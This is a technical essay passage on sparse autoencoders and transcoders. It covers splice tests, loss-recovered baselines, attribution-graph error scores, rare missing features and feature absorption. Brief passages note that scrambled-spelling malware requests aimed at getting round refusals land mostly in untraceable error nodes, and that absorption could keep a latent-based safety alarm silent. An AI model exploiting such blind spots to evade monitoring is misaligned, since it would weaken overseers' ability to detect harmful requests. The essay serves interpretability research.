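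If curved features are the main cause of reconstruction error, the error vector will contain only part of the problem. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found smooth curved arrangements for ages, temperatures, days and colours in layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. Moving an activation along one of these curves, say from Wednesday towards Thursday, changed the model's output smoothly. SAEs could often reconstruct the curves, but they used many redundant latents with mixed roles rather than a small group for the whole curve or one latent for each stretch of it. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that low reconstruction error does not guarantee a coherent account of the manifold. They suggest looking for groups of latents that tend to be active together, or that are rarely active together, because a single latent from such a group may have no sensible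 label.

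## Whether the model uses what the dictionary leaves out

The error vector contains learnable structure, but the model might not use it, which is the third premise. Researchers can test this directly by deleting the error vector and checking how the output changes.

### The splice test

In a splice test, the model runs normally up to some layer, where the experimenter replaces the activation **x** with the reconstruction **x̂** and lets the remaining layers continue. If the model made no use of the error vector, its predictions would not change. Experimenters usually measure the damage by the rise in cross-entropy loss, the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual next token.

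It is hard to tell whether a rise of 0.4 is a lot, so papers often convert it into a percentage called loss recovered:

loss recovered = (*L*₀ − *L*_SAE) / (*L*₀ − *L*) = 1 − (*L*_SAE − *L*) / (*L*₀ − *L*)

Here *L* is the model's normal loss, *L*_SAE is its loss with the reconstruction spliced in, and *L*₀ is the loss of some baseline, usually the same model with the activation set to zero. A very bad baseline makes the denominator large and the score high. If splicing raises a model's loss from 3.0 to 3.4, the correct token gets about a third less probability (e^−0.4 is 0.67), which is serious damage. The score in this example depends on the baseline as follows.

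| Baseline | Loss of the baseline | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Activation set to zero | 12.0 | 95.6% |
| Equal probability for each of 50,000 tokens | 10.8 | 94.9% |
| Token frequencies, ignoring the context | 7.5 | 91.1% |
| A guess from the previous token alone | 5.5 | 84.0% |

These losses are invented, except for 10.8, which is ln 50,000, but the pattern is realistic. Setting the activation to zero can give a higher loss than guessing at random, because the later layers receive an input unlike anything in training and may assign high probability to the wrong tokens. *Causal scrubbing*, which describes a way to test hypotheses about a network's workings, uses a baseline worse than an uninformed guess and warns that the resulting percentage is "not very meaningful as a fraction".

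The score also depends on where the splice happens. Zeroing the residual stream deletes everything the earlier layers computed, whereas zeroing the output of one feedforward layer (an MLP) deletes only that layer's contribution. If zeroing the MLP raises the loss by 1.0, the 79% that Bricken and colleagues reported for their main dictionary would mean that splicing in the reconstruction raises the loss by 0.21, about half the increase in the example that scored 95.6%.

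#### Damage as lost training compute

Gao and colleagues instead propose measuring how much pretraining compute it would take to train a model with the same loss as the spliced one. When they spliced their 16-million-latent SAE into GPT-4, the loss matched that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The same SAE scores 98.2% against the zero baseline.

The two figures are compatible because loss falls very slowly as compute grows. If loss is proportional to *C*^−*b*, where *C* is compute, the spliced model has the same loss as a model trained with a share (*L*/*L*_SAE)^(1/*b*) of the original compute. With an illustrative *b* of 0.05, the rise in loss from 3.0 to 3.4 gives a share of (3.0/3.4)²⁰, or about 8% of the original compute.

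I don't think the 10% indicates which abilities survive. A model trained with a tenth of the compute is probably somewhat worse at most things, while a spliced GPT-4 loses whatever depends on the error vector, and those losses could be concentrated in a few areas. The conversion also requires a family of similar models trained with different amounts of compute, which few researchers outside the large companies have. Still, the 10% is a much better guide than the 98.2% to whether the damage is large.

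Cross-entropy can miss some damage because it depends only on the probability given to the token that came next. A spliced model could give that token the same probability as before but change the probabilities of all the others. Researchers therefore also use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ *P* ln(*P*/*Q*), where *P* is the original model's probability for each possible next token and *Q* is the spliced model's. The divergence is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

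Reconstruction error predicts this damage only under some conditions. Gao and colleagues found a clean power law between squared error and KL divergence when they changed only the dictionary size, but this relation could break when they changed the number of active latents after training. A research log called *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026) reports that in the middle layers of larger models, at fixed sparsity, explained variance rises because the activations' variance grows, while the spliced model's behaviour gets worse.

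### The dispute over "pathological" errors

A rise in loss shows that the later layers respond to the error vector's absence, but they might respond just as much to any displacement of that length. Wes Gurnee tested this in March 2024 on GPT-2 small, using 2 million tokens. The KL divergence from the original predictions was 2.2 to 4.5 times as high when he replaced residual stream activations with their SAE reconstructions as when he moved each activation the same distance in a random direction. Gurnee called the errors pathological. To check whether errors were building up from token to token, he replaced the activation at only one position, and the gap remained.

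The result depends heavily on what "random" means. For a small displacement **δ**, the KL divergence is approximately ½ **δ**ᵀ*F***δ**, where the matrix *F* describes how sensitive the output is to each direction. An isotropic displacement, which favours no direction, spreads its squared length evenly over all 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small. Suppose that activations vary along only 150 of these dimensions, and that the output is equally sensitive to those 150 and insensitive to the rest. The isotropic displacement then has about 20% of its squared length in those 150. The SAE's error lies entirely within them, because it is the difference between two vectors that do. It therefore produces about five times the KL divergence of an isotropic displacement of the same length, even if its direction within the 150 dimensions is random.

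Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, had already found that the model is much less sensitive to isotropic noise than to random vectors with the mean and covariance of real activations. They did not test SAE errors, and each of their directions ran from the original activation towards another vector, so moving along it also subtracted part of the original. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, fixed this problem by using the difference between two unrelated vectors, then reran Gurnee's test.

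| Direction of the random displacement | What the comparison assumes |
|---|---|
| Isotropic | Errors are as likely to lie where activations never vary as where they do |
| From the original activation towards another one | Partly erasing the original is a fair comparison for an SAE error |
| Difference of two random vectors with the activations' covariance | Only the covariance matters, and not, for example, how activations cluster |
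| Difference of two real activations | An error resembles a mixture of features from two unrelated texts |

With isotropic displacements, they confirmed Gurnee's finding. With either kind of difference, the average damage was generally much closer to the damage from splicing. In layer 6 the gap nearly disappeared for SAEs with a wide range of L0 values, but the remaining gap varied considerably from layer to layer, and they don't explain why.

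I think Lee and Heimersheim are right that the errors do not look pathological on average. But this is poor support for the third premise. If the model did not use the error vector, splicing should do far less damage than a matched random displacement, and in GPT-2 it does roughly as much. The errors are ordinary in the sense that the model is about as sensitive to them as to the differences between real texts. The comparison does not show why splicing does damage, because a random displacement adds false information, while a splice may remove true information, add false information through badly chosen latents, or both.

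A large reconstruction error can still have little effect on the model's output if the SAE is trained with that aim. Lee and Heimersheim also tested end-to-end SAEs, which learn to preserve the model's output instead of its activations. These SAEs leave large errors, but moving an activation along the error direction has little effect up to a distance of about 50, when two real activations are on average 82 apart. Beyond 50, the effect rises steeply. An SAE trained only on the output might preserve it through different computations in the later layers, so a variant is also trained to reproduce those layers' activations.

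The steep rise fits an observation by Heimersheim and Mendel, who rotated real activations towards random ones and found that the output barely changed for the first 40 degrees or so. They suggest that the network corrects small errors, though they warn that there may be a trivial explanation. If such plateaus are common, a splice that does no damage is weaker evidence than it seems that the model doesn't use what the dictionary leaves out. An error vector might contain a real feature but be too short to push the activation off its plateau, and errors at several layers might together change the output even if none does so alone. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024), artificial activations built from latents with realistic statistics and geometry lacked the plateaus, which suggests that a list of active latents also misses something about real activations.

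### Giving the remainder a place in the circuit

Researchers can learn little about a particular behaviour from average loss over general text, so they look for a circuit, a small part of the network's computation that accounts for how the model does a given task. A circuit made only of latents is incomplete, because the latents do not add up to the activation. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) solved this by making the error vector a component in its own right. Adding it to the reconstruction gives back the exact activation, so writing the computation this way does not change the model's output. Each latent is a node in a graph, as is each error vector, and there is one error vector per token position at each SAE. The error nodes collect whatever influence the latents cannot account for.

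Marks and colleagues used Pythia-70M, a very small language model, with SAEs on the residual stream and on the attention and MLP outputs of every layer. The error vectors accounted for 1% to 15% of the variance. The task was subject–verb agreement, such as continuing "The parents" with "are" rather than "is". They measured a node's importance by its indirect effect, which is how far the model's preference between "is" and "are" moves when the model runs on "The teacher" with that one node set to the value it has on "The teachers". Doing this for every node would take too long, so they estimated the effects from gradients and kept the nodes whose estimated effects exceeded a threshold.

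To test a circuit *C*, they set every node outside it to its average value. If *m*(*C*) is the model's resulting preference for the correct verb form, *M* is the full model and ∅ is the empty circuit, then

faithfulness(*C*) = [*m*(*C*) − *m*(∅)] / [*m*(*M*) − *m*(∅)].

A circuit that reproduces the full preference scores 1. Completeness is the faithfulness of everything *outside* the circuit, and it should be close to 0, since otherwise the rest of the model can still do part of the task. (Completeness of a taxonomy of behaviours is an unrelated idea.)

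Fewer than 100 nodes, including error nodes, explained most of the model's performance, whereas circuits made of neurons needed about 1,500 to explain half. But an error node is an entire vector and can hold far more information than a single latent or neuron, so Marks and colleagues repeated the test without error nodes. Removing those in the residual stream severely disrupted the model and lowered the best performance any circuit could reach. Removing only the attention and MLP errors did less harm. *RelP* (2025) found the same pattern with a different way of estimating importance. We would expect this if the damage depends on how much information passes through a node, because the residual stream contains the outputs of all earlier layers, while an MLP output comes from only one.

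The completeness test seems to show the opposite, because removing a few nodes from the circuit destroyed the model's performance even with every error node left in place. The error nodes therefore cannot replace the latents, but the latents alone are not sufficient either. For this task, the third premise fails for the residual stream and is closer to true for the other two kinds of output.

A circuit small enough to read may explain much less than the best one. For agreement across a relative clause ("The athlete that the managers like…"), Marks and colleagues raised the threshold for keeping nodes until 86 remained. They could describe what these nodes did, including latents that detect the subject's number and others that detect where the clause begins, but the circuit's faithfulness was 0.21.

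### Attribution graphs

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, March 2025) applies the same idea to much larger models, using transcoders instead of SAEs. A transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input through a layer of sparse latents, so it stands in for the MLP's computation. In the paper's cross-layer transcoders, each latent reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The largest had 10 million latents for an 18-layer research model, with a reconstruction error of about 11.5%, and 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, with an error of about 21.7%.

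Replacing all the MLPs at once is a very demanding splice test, because every layer's errors feed into the next. On test prompts where the original 18-layer model was right but less than 80% confident, its most likely next token stayed the same only half the time. To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add the errors back as constants and hold the attention patterns fixed, which determine how much each token draws on the others. The corrected model's output then matches the original's exactly, but *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that this is true only for that prompt, because the errors are specific to it.

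The result is an attribution graph whose nodes are prompt tokens, active latents and errors. Its edges show how much each node contributes to later latents and to the output. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so they "pop out of nowhere" in the graph, although in the real model they result from the prompt.

#### The two scores

Two scores measure how much of a graph runs through error nodes. First take the absolute value of every edge and rescale so that the edges into each node sum to 1. Let *A* be the matrix of these shares. The influence of one node on another along all paths is then given by

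*B* = *A* + *A*² + *A*³ + … = (*I* − *A*)⁻¹ − *I*.

Let *w*_s be the influence of node *s* on the output, counting the output itself as 1. Every path starts at either a prompt token or an error node, so the influences of these starting points sum to 1. The replacement score is the part that starts at prompt tokens:

*R* = Σ_tokens *w*_s = 1 − Σ_errors *w*_s.

The completeness score looks at each node's immediate inputs. If *e*_t is the share of node *t*'s input that comes directly from error nodes, then

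completeness = Σ_t *w*_t(1 − *e*_t) / Σ_t *w*_t,

where the sums cover all nodes that have inputs. This is a different quantity from completeness in Marks and colleagues' test, and here a high value is good.

Consider a graph with one prompt token, two latents P and Q, and an output.

| Node | Where its input comes from | Influence on the output |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 100% from Q | 1 |
| Q | 80% from P, 20% from an error node | 1 |
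| P | 87.5% from the prompt token, 12.5% from an error node | 0.8 |

The error node feeding Q has an influence of 0.2, and the one feeding P has 0.125 × 0.8 = 0.1. Together, the two error nodes account for 30% of the influence on the output, so the replacement score is 0.70. The completeness score is (1 + 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.875)/2.8, or 0.89.

Completeness is higher because it averages over the steps of the chain, whereas a path counts towards the replacement score only if it avoids error nodes all the way back to the prompt. With these definitions, completeness equals 1 − (1 − *R*)/*W*, where *R* is the replacement score and *W* is the average number of steps in a path, 2.8 in this example. A long chain can therefore have a high completeness score even when much of its influence comes from errors. For a prompt that the model completes with "telephone", Ameisen and colleagues report a replacement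 score of 0.61 and a completeness score of 0.80 with a cross-layer transcoder. With a set of ordinary transcoders, one per layer, completeness is almost the same, at 0.78, but the replacement score is only 0.37. The formula implies that paths average about two steps with the cross-layer transcoder and about three with the per-layer transcoders.

#### What a 30% error share means

In the small graph, 70% of the influence, as the graph measures it, leads back to the prompt through latents. The labels on P and Q may be wrong or too coarse, so this doesn't mean that anyone understands that 70%.

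We also can't conclude that the errors account for 30% of the answer, because a component's share doesn't measure the effect of removing it. Suppose Q receives 4 units from P and 1 from its error node, and fires only if the total exceeds 4.5. The error node's share is 20%, but without it Q does not fire and the whole path to the output disappears. If P contributed 8 units and the error node −2, the error node's share would still be 20%, because the calculation uses absolute values, but removing it would make Q *more* active.

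The 30% also doesn't measure how many features are missing. It could come from one absent latent or from thousands of small inaccuracies in latents that are present. Since the error nodes have no inputs, the graph can't show whether the missing part computes something new or repeats what P already does.

Even a replacement score of 1 would leave things out, because the score measures only influence with the attention patterns taken as given. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku in which year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traced the answer to a latent for tokens that follow "(b)", but did not show how the model identified B as correct. Further work found three latents that seem to mark correct answers, and their effect depends on where the model attends. By default, graphs also omit latents that are inactive because something suppressed them.

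#### How often the graphs help

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They estimate that it gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in the successful cases, they add, it captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

Those successes still support claims that a mechanism exists. On the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph showed latents for Dallas activating latents for Texas, which helped produce "Austin". When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas latents' activity with that of California latents, the model answered "Sacramento". To test their graphs, Ameisen and colleagues switched off latents one at a time on 20 prompts. The graphs' influence scores had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the actual effects on later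 latents.

Claims that the model lacks a mechanism are much weaker than claims that it has one. In about half of the poems they examined, Lindsey and colleagues found that the model had activated latents for a rhyming word before starting the line that would end with it. In the other half, either the model did not plan or the transcoder had no latent for the planned word, and the graphs can't show which.

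One failure bears on the fourth premise, that what a researcher is looking for is no more likely to be in the remainder than elsewhere. Ameisen and colleagues gave the model a request for malware written with scrambled spelling and capitals, which it refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had triggered the refusal. They were not surprised, because the prompt is very unlike typical text and the transcoder probably predicts the model's activity badly there. But people trying to get around a model's safeguards often write unusual prompts, so the remainder may well be largest where a safety researcher most needs the graph.

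### Error shares in later work

The few replacement scores published in 2026 are higher than Anthropic's for the telephone prompt. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) presents open software for training cross-layer transcoders and reports scores of about 0.8 for replacement and 0.95 for completeness on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B.

| Graph | Influence from error nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
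| 18-layer model, cross-layer transcoder, one prompt (Ameisen and colleagues) | 39% | 0.80 |
| 18-layer model, one transcoder per layer, same prompt (Ameisen and colleagues) | 63% | 0.78 |
| GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, cross-layer transcoders (Draye and colleagues) | about 20% | about 0.95 |
| GPT-2, "The opposite of 'large' is" (Draye and colleagues) | 23% | not given |

The models and prompts differ, and small models on short prompts are probably easier, so we can't conclude that the error share halved in a year. Draye and colleagues also tried to train transcoders on the replacement score instead of reconstruction error, but this made training unstable and the results noisy.

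Other recent studies report no error share, sometimes because their graphs have no error nodes. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) lists only token embeddings, active latents and output scores as nodes. Such a graph can look complete no matter how much the transcoders miss. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026), which studies how training for reasoning changed a model, has a better reason for leaving out error nodes. It takes the text to be explained from the approximating model, which has no error relative to itself. The explanation therefore applies to the approximation, and how well it applies to the real model is a separate question.

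Even a high score would need checking against the original network. *DifFRACT* (2026), which extends circuit tracing to an image generator, does this by removing the 30 most influential latents from the original model one at a time. The graph predicts the largest effects well, but its predictions for weak and moderate influences are more scattered, especially in the part of the network that processes text.

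A more radical solution is to do without a learned dictionary. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) returns to individual neurons, which leave no reconstruction error because they are the model's own components. On Marks and colleagues' agreement task, about 200 MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B reached nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. Neurons had looked much worse than SAEs in earlier comparisons, partly because those comparisons used the MLP's output. Using the values just before the MLP's final matrix instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better method of estimating importance closed most of the remaining gap with SAEs.

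Agreement is a simple task with two possible answers, and it is unclear how well this carries over to decisions such as whether to refuse a request. Human raters in Marks and colleagues' study also found neurons in Pythia-70M significantly harder to interpret than latents, so a circuit with no error nodes may still have many nodes that nobody can name.

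## Features that no latent represents

Counting the features a dictionary lacks requires an independent idea of what the model represents, because neither the length of the error vector nor the drop in performance from deleting that vector shows how many are missing. The easiest way to get that idea is to look at what the model can generate text about.

### The argument from San Francisco

Chris Olah made the best-known estimate in a July 2024 note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*. His team had recently trained an SAE that found about 13 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet. It had latents for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, but Claude could also answer questions about the city's small coffee shops and street intersections. Olah supposed that each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such shops, streets and parks, which suggests that Claude has at least a hundred times as many features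 as the SAE found, or over a billion. Claude could also identify Olah, though the team was far from finding a latent for him. There might also be features for memorised passages, which could be very numerous and extremely rare.

Olah called these rare features a kind of "dark matter" (Engels and colleagues later used the phrase for the error vector). He thought they might be the vast majority of all features, though less important because each is so uncommon. He also thought it might be impossible to find features rarer than some level without much more efficient methods.

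A dictionary can miss features on this scale and still have low reconstruction error. Suppose the *i*-th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to 1/*i* (Zipf's law), and all features are equally strong and don't overlap. If a model has 1.3 billion features and the dictionary represents the most common 13 million, the missing 99% account for only about a fifth of the variance. If frequency instead falls as 1/*i*^1.5, they account for about 0.02%. A low FVU therefore puts almost no limit on the number of missing features.

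#### Whether every fact needs a feature

Olah's estimate applies a ratio from San Francisco to the whole dictionary, but a latent for closing brackets probably doesn't have a hundred undiscovered, more specific relatives. Zipf's law gives a similar estimate without that extrapolation. If a concept is a hundredth as common as the rarest one in the dictionary, its rank by frequency is a hundred times lower, so reaching it takes a dictionary a hundred times as large.

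It is more doubtful that each place Claude knows has its own direction in activation space. Intersections are the weakest example, because a model with features for 1,000 streets can represent any of 499,500 pairs by activating two features at once, and its weights can then map the pair to whatever is on that corner. Models might also represent places on something like a two-dimensional map that holds thousands of corners. Elsewhere in the same update, Olah compares such a multidimensional feature to an infinite, continuous collection of one-dimensional features, none of which is privileged. If a model stores things this way, there is no definite number of missing features.

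Coffee shops are a better example. Their names often consist of ordinary words, so the model has to distinguish each combination from all others before it can recall the address. But it might go straight from the name to general features for cafés, San Francisco and the street, without forming a direction for the shop itself in the layer the SAE covers. Olah's figure is therefore a reasonable guess at how many things the model can tell apart, but it is too uncertain to serve as a lower bound on missing features.

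### Rare concepts and the size of the dictionary

Olah's colleagues had already compared their dictionaries with lists of things that Claude 3 Sonnet knows. They gave the model a phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and took the five latents most active on its last token. Claude wrote an explanation of each latent, and a person judged whether any explanation was specific to the concept. Claude could list all the London boroughs, but even the largest dictionary, with 34 million latents, had latents for only about 60% of them.

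The team then took 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods) and found that a concept's frequency in text largely determined whether it had a latent. If *n* is the number of latents that ever fire, a concept had an even chance of having its own latent at a frequency slightly below 1/*n*. Roughly the same threshold applied in all four categories and for dictionaries of 1, 4 and 34 million latents. About 12 million latents in the largest dictionary ever fired, so its threshold was a little under one mention in 12 million tokens. A dictionary would be expected to need about a billion working latents to represent a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. The team believed that it was probably orders of magnitude short of a full list of features, and that finding them all with existing methods would take more computing power than training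 the model had.

This is expected, since leaving out a rare feature increases the training loss so little. It also means that the fourth premise, that what a researcher is looking for is no more likely to be in the remainder than elsewhere, is false for anything rare.

The test would miss a latent outside the top five, and the frequencies came from a simple text search, which counts every "lead" as the metal. A more serious problem is that the SAEs were trained on text much like the model's own training data, so if a rare element has no latent, the SAE may have missed the feature or the model may never have formed one. Even without a dedicated latent, the reconstruction may still contain the concept, since latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together specify New York City.

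### Dictionaries for chess and Othello

Telling a missing latent from a missing feature requires a model whose features are known. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, used two small transformers, one trained only on chess transcripts and the other only on Othello transcripts. The transcripts list moves, not board positions, but linear probes can read the position of the pieces from the activations almost perfectly. The models are therefore known to encode properties such as "there is a knight on f3". Chess has 768 of these properties (12 kinds of piece on 64 squares) and Othello has 128.

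They trained over 500 SAEs on each model and scored them in two ways. The first, which they call coverage, treats each latent as a detector that is on when its activity exceeds some fraction of its maximum. A detector's precision *P* is the share of its firings that are correct, its recall *R* is the share of instances it catches, and F1 = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). For a set *G* of properties,

coverage = (1/|*G*|) Σ_g max_i F1(latent *i*, property *g*).

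The first score rates each property on the researchers' list by the best single latent for it, and leaves out any property not on the list. The second score, board reconstruction, uses the latents together. On 1,000 games, the researchers identified the properties that each latent detects with a precision of at least 0.95. On 1,000 other games, they marked a property as present whenever any of its latents fired, and computed the F1 score of the resulting board.

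| Best result | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on a model with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE on the trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The best SAEs retain most of the board state even though the average square has no good latent of its own. This can happen because a latent may be precise and still miss most instances. Suppose a latent fires only when there is a knight on f3 and the king has castled. Its precision for "knight on f3" is perfect, but if it fires in only a third of the positions with a knight there, its F1 is 0.5, and several other latents have to cover the rest. The dictionary then contains the information, but no single latent represents "knight on f3".

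A coverage of 0.48 therefore doesn't mean that the SAE found 48% of the features. Even a latent that carries no information can score above zero. If it is always on, it scores 2*p*/(1 + *p*) for a property that holds on a share *p* of boards, or 0.33 if *p* is 20%. Othello discs are common, which probably explains part of the coverage of 0.27 for the model with random weights.

L0 and loss recovered might not have exposed the gap, because SAEs with 8,192 latents looked no better on them than SAEs with 4,096, even though the larger ones did better on coverage and reconstruction. The coverage and reconstruction scores depend on the researchers choosing the right concepts. The latents mostly track pieces relative to the player about to move, so a list of concepts based on black and white would have matched them badly. Karvonen and colleagues avoided this by using only positions where White was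 about to move.

### Synthetic data with 3,200 known features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, removed the doubt about which concepts are right by making up the features themselves. They drew 3,200 random directions **f**ᵢ in a space of 100 dimensions and built each artificial activation as

**x** = Σᵢ *b*ᵢ *c*ᵢ **f**ᵢ,

where *b*ᵢ is 1 if feature *i* is present and 0 otherwise, and *c*ᵢ is a random strength. About 20 features were present at a time. The SAEs had exactly 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, so they had every advantage that matching the truth could give. The researchers compared each feature with the latent closest to it in direction, and looked for a cosine similarity above 0.8.

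When all features were equally common, the TopK sparse autoencoder recovered 99.9% of them. Three other leading designs (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features; BatchTopK found 3 of 3,200.

In the more realistic version, the frequencies ranged from about one in 16 to one in 300,000. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three only 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent.

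Explained variance is a poor measure of feature recovery here. If frequencies are spread evenly over 4.3 powers of ten, the most common fraction *u* of the features accounts for 1 − 10^(−4.3*u*) of all occurrences. If recovery went strictly by frequency, the 8% of features that the weaker designs found would account for about 55% of occurrences, and TopK's 43% would account for almost 99%. Yet the weaker designs explained as much variance as TopK, so they must have rebuilt much of the activations from mixtures of latents that match no real feature.

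It is less clear how far this applies to language models. The features occur independently, which real ones do not. They are also more crowded, with 20 features in 100 dimensions, or one for every five, whereas the SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained on a real model have one active latent for every 7 to 29 dimensions. On SynthSAEBench, a synthetic benchmark with correlated features, the designs ranked similarly but the gap was smaller. With 100 active latents, Matryoshka explained 84% of the variance and its latents had an average best similarity of 0.375 to the true features, compared with 95% and 0.825 for TopK.

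Recovery rates also vary widely with the settings. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, cites an experiment with 128 artificial features in which TopK's recovery fell from 98.4% to 23.4% when the number of active latents rose from 20 to 50. The 7% to 9% figure is therefore not a reliable estimate of the share of features that SAEs find in language models. The experiments still show that a dictionary of the right size can explain most of the variance while missing most of the features.

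### Random dictionaries that score well

Real activations come with no answer key, so researchers judge SAEs by indirect tests. Korznikov and colleagues asked whether those tests would notice if the dictionary had learned little. They trained SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, each with 73,728 latents, and compared them with three handicapped versions:

- In the frozen decoder, the latents keep the random directions they started with.
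- In the soft-frozen decoder, the directions may move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points.
- In the frozen encoder, the random weights that decide what each latent responds to stay fixed, while its threshold and output direction can learn.

| BatchTopK SAE, L0 of 160 | Explained variance | Probing with one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
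| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Probing with one latent measures how accurately the best latent for a concept, such as the sentiment of a review, predicts that concept, where chance is 0.5. Causal editing tests whether swapping some latents changes one fact about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others, such as the language people speak there. In automated interpretation, the soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 and the fully trained one 0.90. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) had similarly found, in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, that latents were about equally interpretable whether the SAE had trained on a real transformer or on one with random weights.

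Korznikov and colleagues conclude that passing the standard tests doesn't prove that an SAE has found meaningful features. They stress that they are criticizing the tests, not judging SAEs.

That restraint is warranted, because two of the three versions are less random than they sound. Their encoders are trained freely, and the encoder determines when a latent fires. A latent can therefore learn to respond to a real property even if its output direction is random, and both automated interpretation and probing depend on when latents fire. The soft-frozen version also has more freedom than the cosine limit suggests. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can have a similarity of 0.6 to any feature perpendicular to that starting direction, which is high in a space with 2,304 dimensions. The frozen encoder is the stricter test of whether meaningful firing patterns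 need training, and only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7 in automated interpretation.

The gaps are also larger than "matching" implies. Across models and layers, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better on explained variance in all 30 comparisons, on probing in 21 of 30, and on causal editing in 20 of 30.

*SAE-Audit* (2026), which uses SAE latents to check predictions about clinical trials, is the closest thing to a reply. For each known attribute of a trial, it selects the best latent on half the trials and scores it on the other half. Trained latents reached an average F1 of 0.40, compared with 0.22 for random directions and 0.14 for neurons, so training clearly helps a latent match a concept. But a probe on the SAE's latents predicted whether a trial would be completed only 1.8 percentage points better than a probe on random directions, and the confidence interval included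 zero. The result therefore depends on the test, and some common tests are unreliable. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited the standard test suite, SAEBench, and recommended dropping two of its metrics because they performed badly.

The board-game scores separate real structure from random structure (0.85 against 0.01 for chess). This works because they start from a list of what the model represents, and no such list exists for a general language model.

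### Absorption

A dictionary can also have a latent for a feature and still miss many of its instances. Suppose a model represents that a word starts with the letter L, and an SAE has one latent for this feature and another for the word "lion". Absorption occurs if the "lion" latent represents the first letter in place of the L latent, which then fires on "lamp" and "ladder" but not on "lion".

The sparsity penalty encourages absorption, in which the lion latent also represents the fact that "lion" starts with L, and the L latent stays inactive on that word. Let **s** be the direction for starting with L and **l** the direction for lions, perpendicular and both of length 1, and suppose that the activation on "lion" is **s** + **l**. Two separate latents, each active at 1, incur a penalty of 2*λ*. A lion latent that points along (**s** + **l**)/√2 can produce the same activation alone, with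 an activity of √2 and a penalty of about 1.41*λ*. The L latent is still active on other words that start with L. In a TopK SAE, absorption frees one of the *k* places for active latents. In both cases the reconstruction is just as good, so absorption does not show up in the error vector.

David Chanin and colleagues documented feature absorption in *A is for Absorption* (2024). According to *Tree SAE* (2026), they trained a linear probe to find the direction for a word's first letter, picked out the latents that best detect the letter, and counted the cases in which these latents failed. Gemma Scope SAEs varied widely in precision and recall, and none matched the probe. In a case study, the absorbing latent carried the first-letter information that the model used, while the latent with the right label was inactive. Changing the SAE's settings reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

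First letters are a convenient test because the right answer is always known, but the argument applies wherever one feature always accompanies a more general one. The office model, for example, represents a lapsed permission. If expired passwords are common enough to have their own latent, that latent may absorb the general feature, and an alarm attached to "lapsed permission" would not go off for them. The alarm might still work perfectly on the examples used to check it.

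### Sensitivity and specificity

Absorption is one reason a latent can be less complete than its label suggests. In the same update as Olah's note, Nicholas Turner, Adam Jermyn and Joshua Batson of Anthropic measured the overall size of this gap for a few latents. They define specificity as the probability that a concept is present given that the latent fires, and sensitivity as the probability that the latent fires given that the concept is present. Outside interpretability, specificity is usually called precision. Specificity is easier to measure because one can read the passages on which the latent fires, whereas measuring sensitivity requires finding instances of the concept without using the latent.

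One team had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate 160,000 snippets of text from 0 to 10 for their relevance to four concepts that the team had earlier used to showcase its latents. One of these, the Golden Gate Bridge, was too rare to test. For the other three, neuroscience, transit infrastructure and tourist attractions, the team took the snippets rated 9 or 10 and counted a success if the latent fired on any of a snippet's 128 tokens. Even by this generous criterion, the latents didn't fire on most of the snippets. For example, the neuroscience latent didn't fire anywhere in a passage rated 10 about nerve fibres failing to grow through scar tissue.

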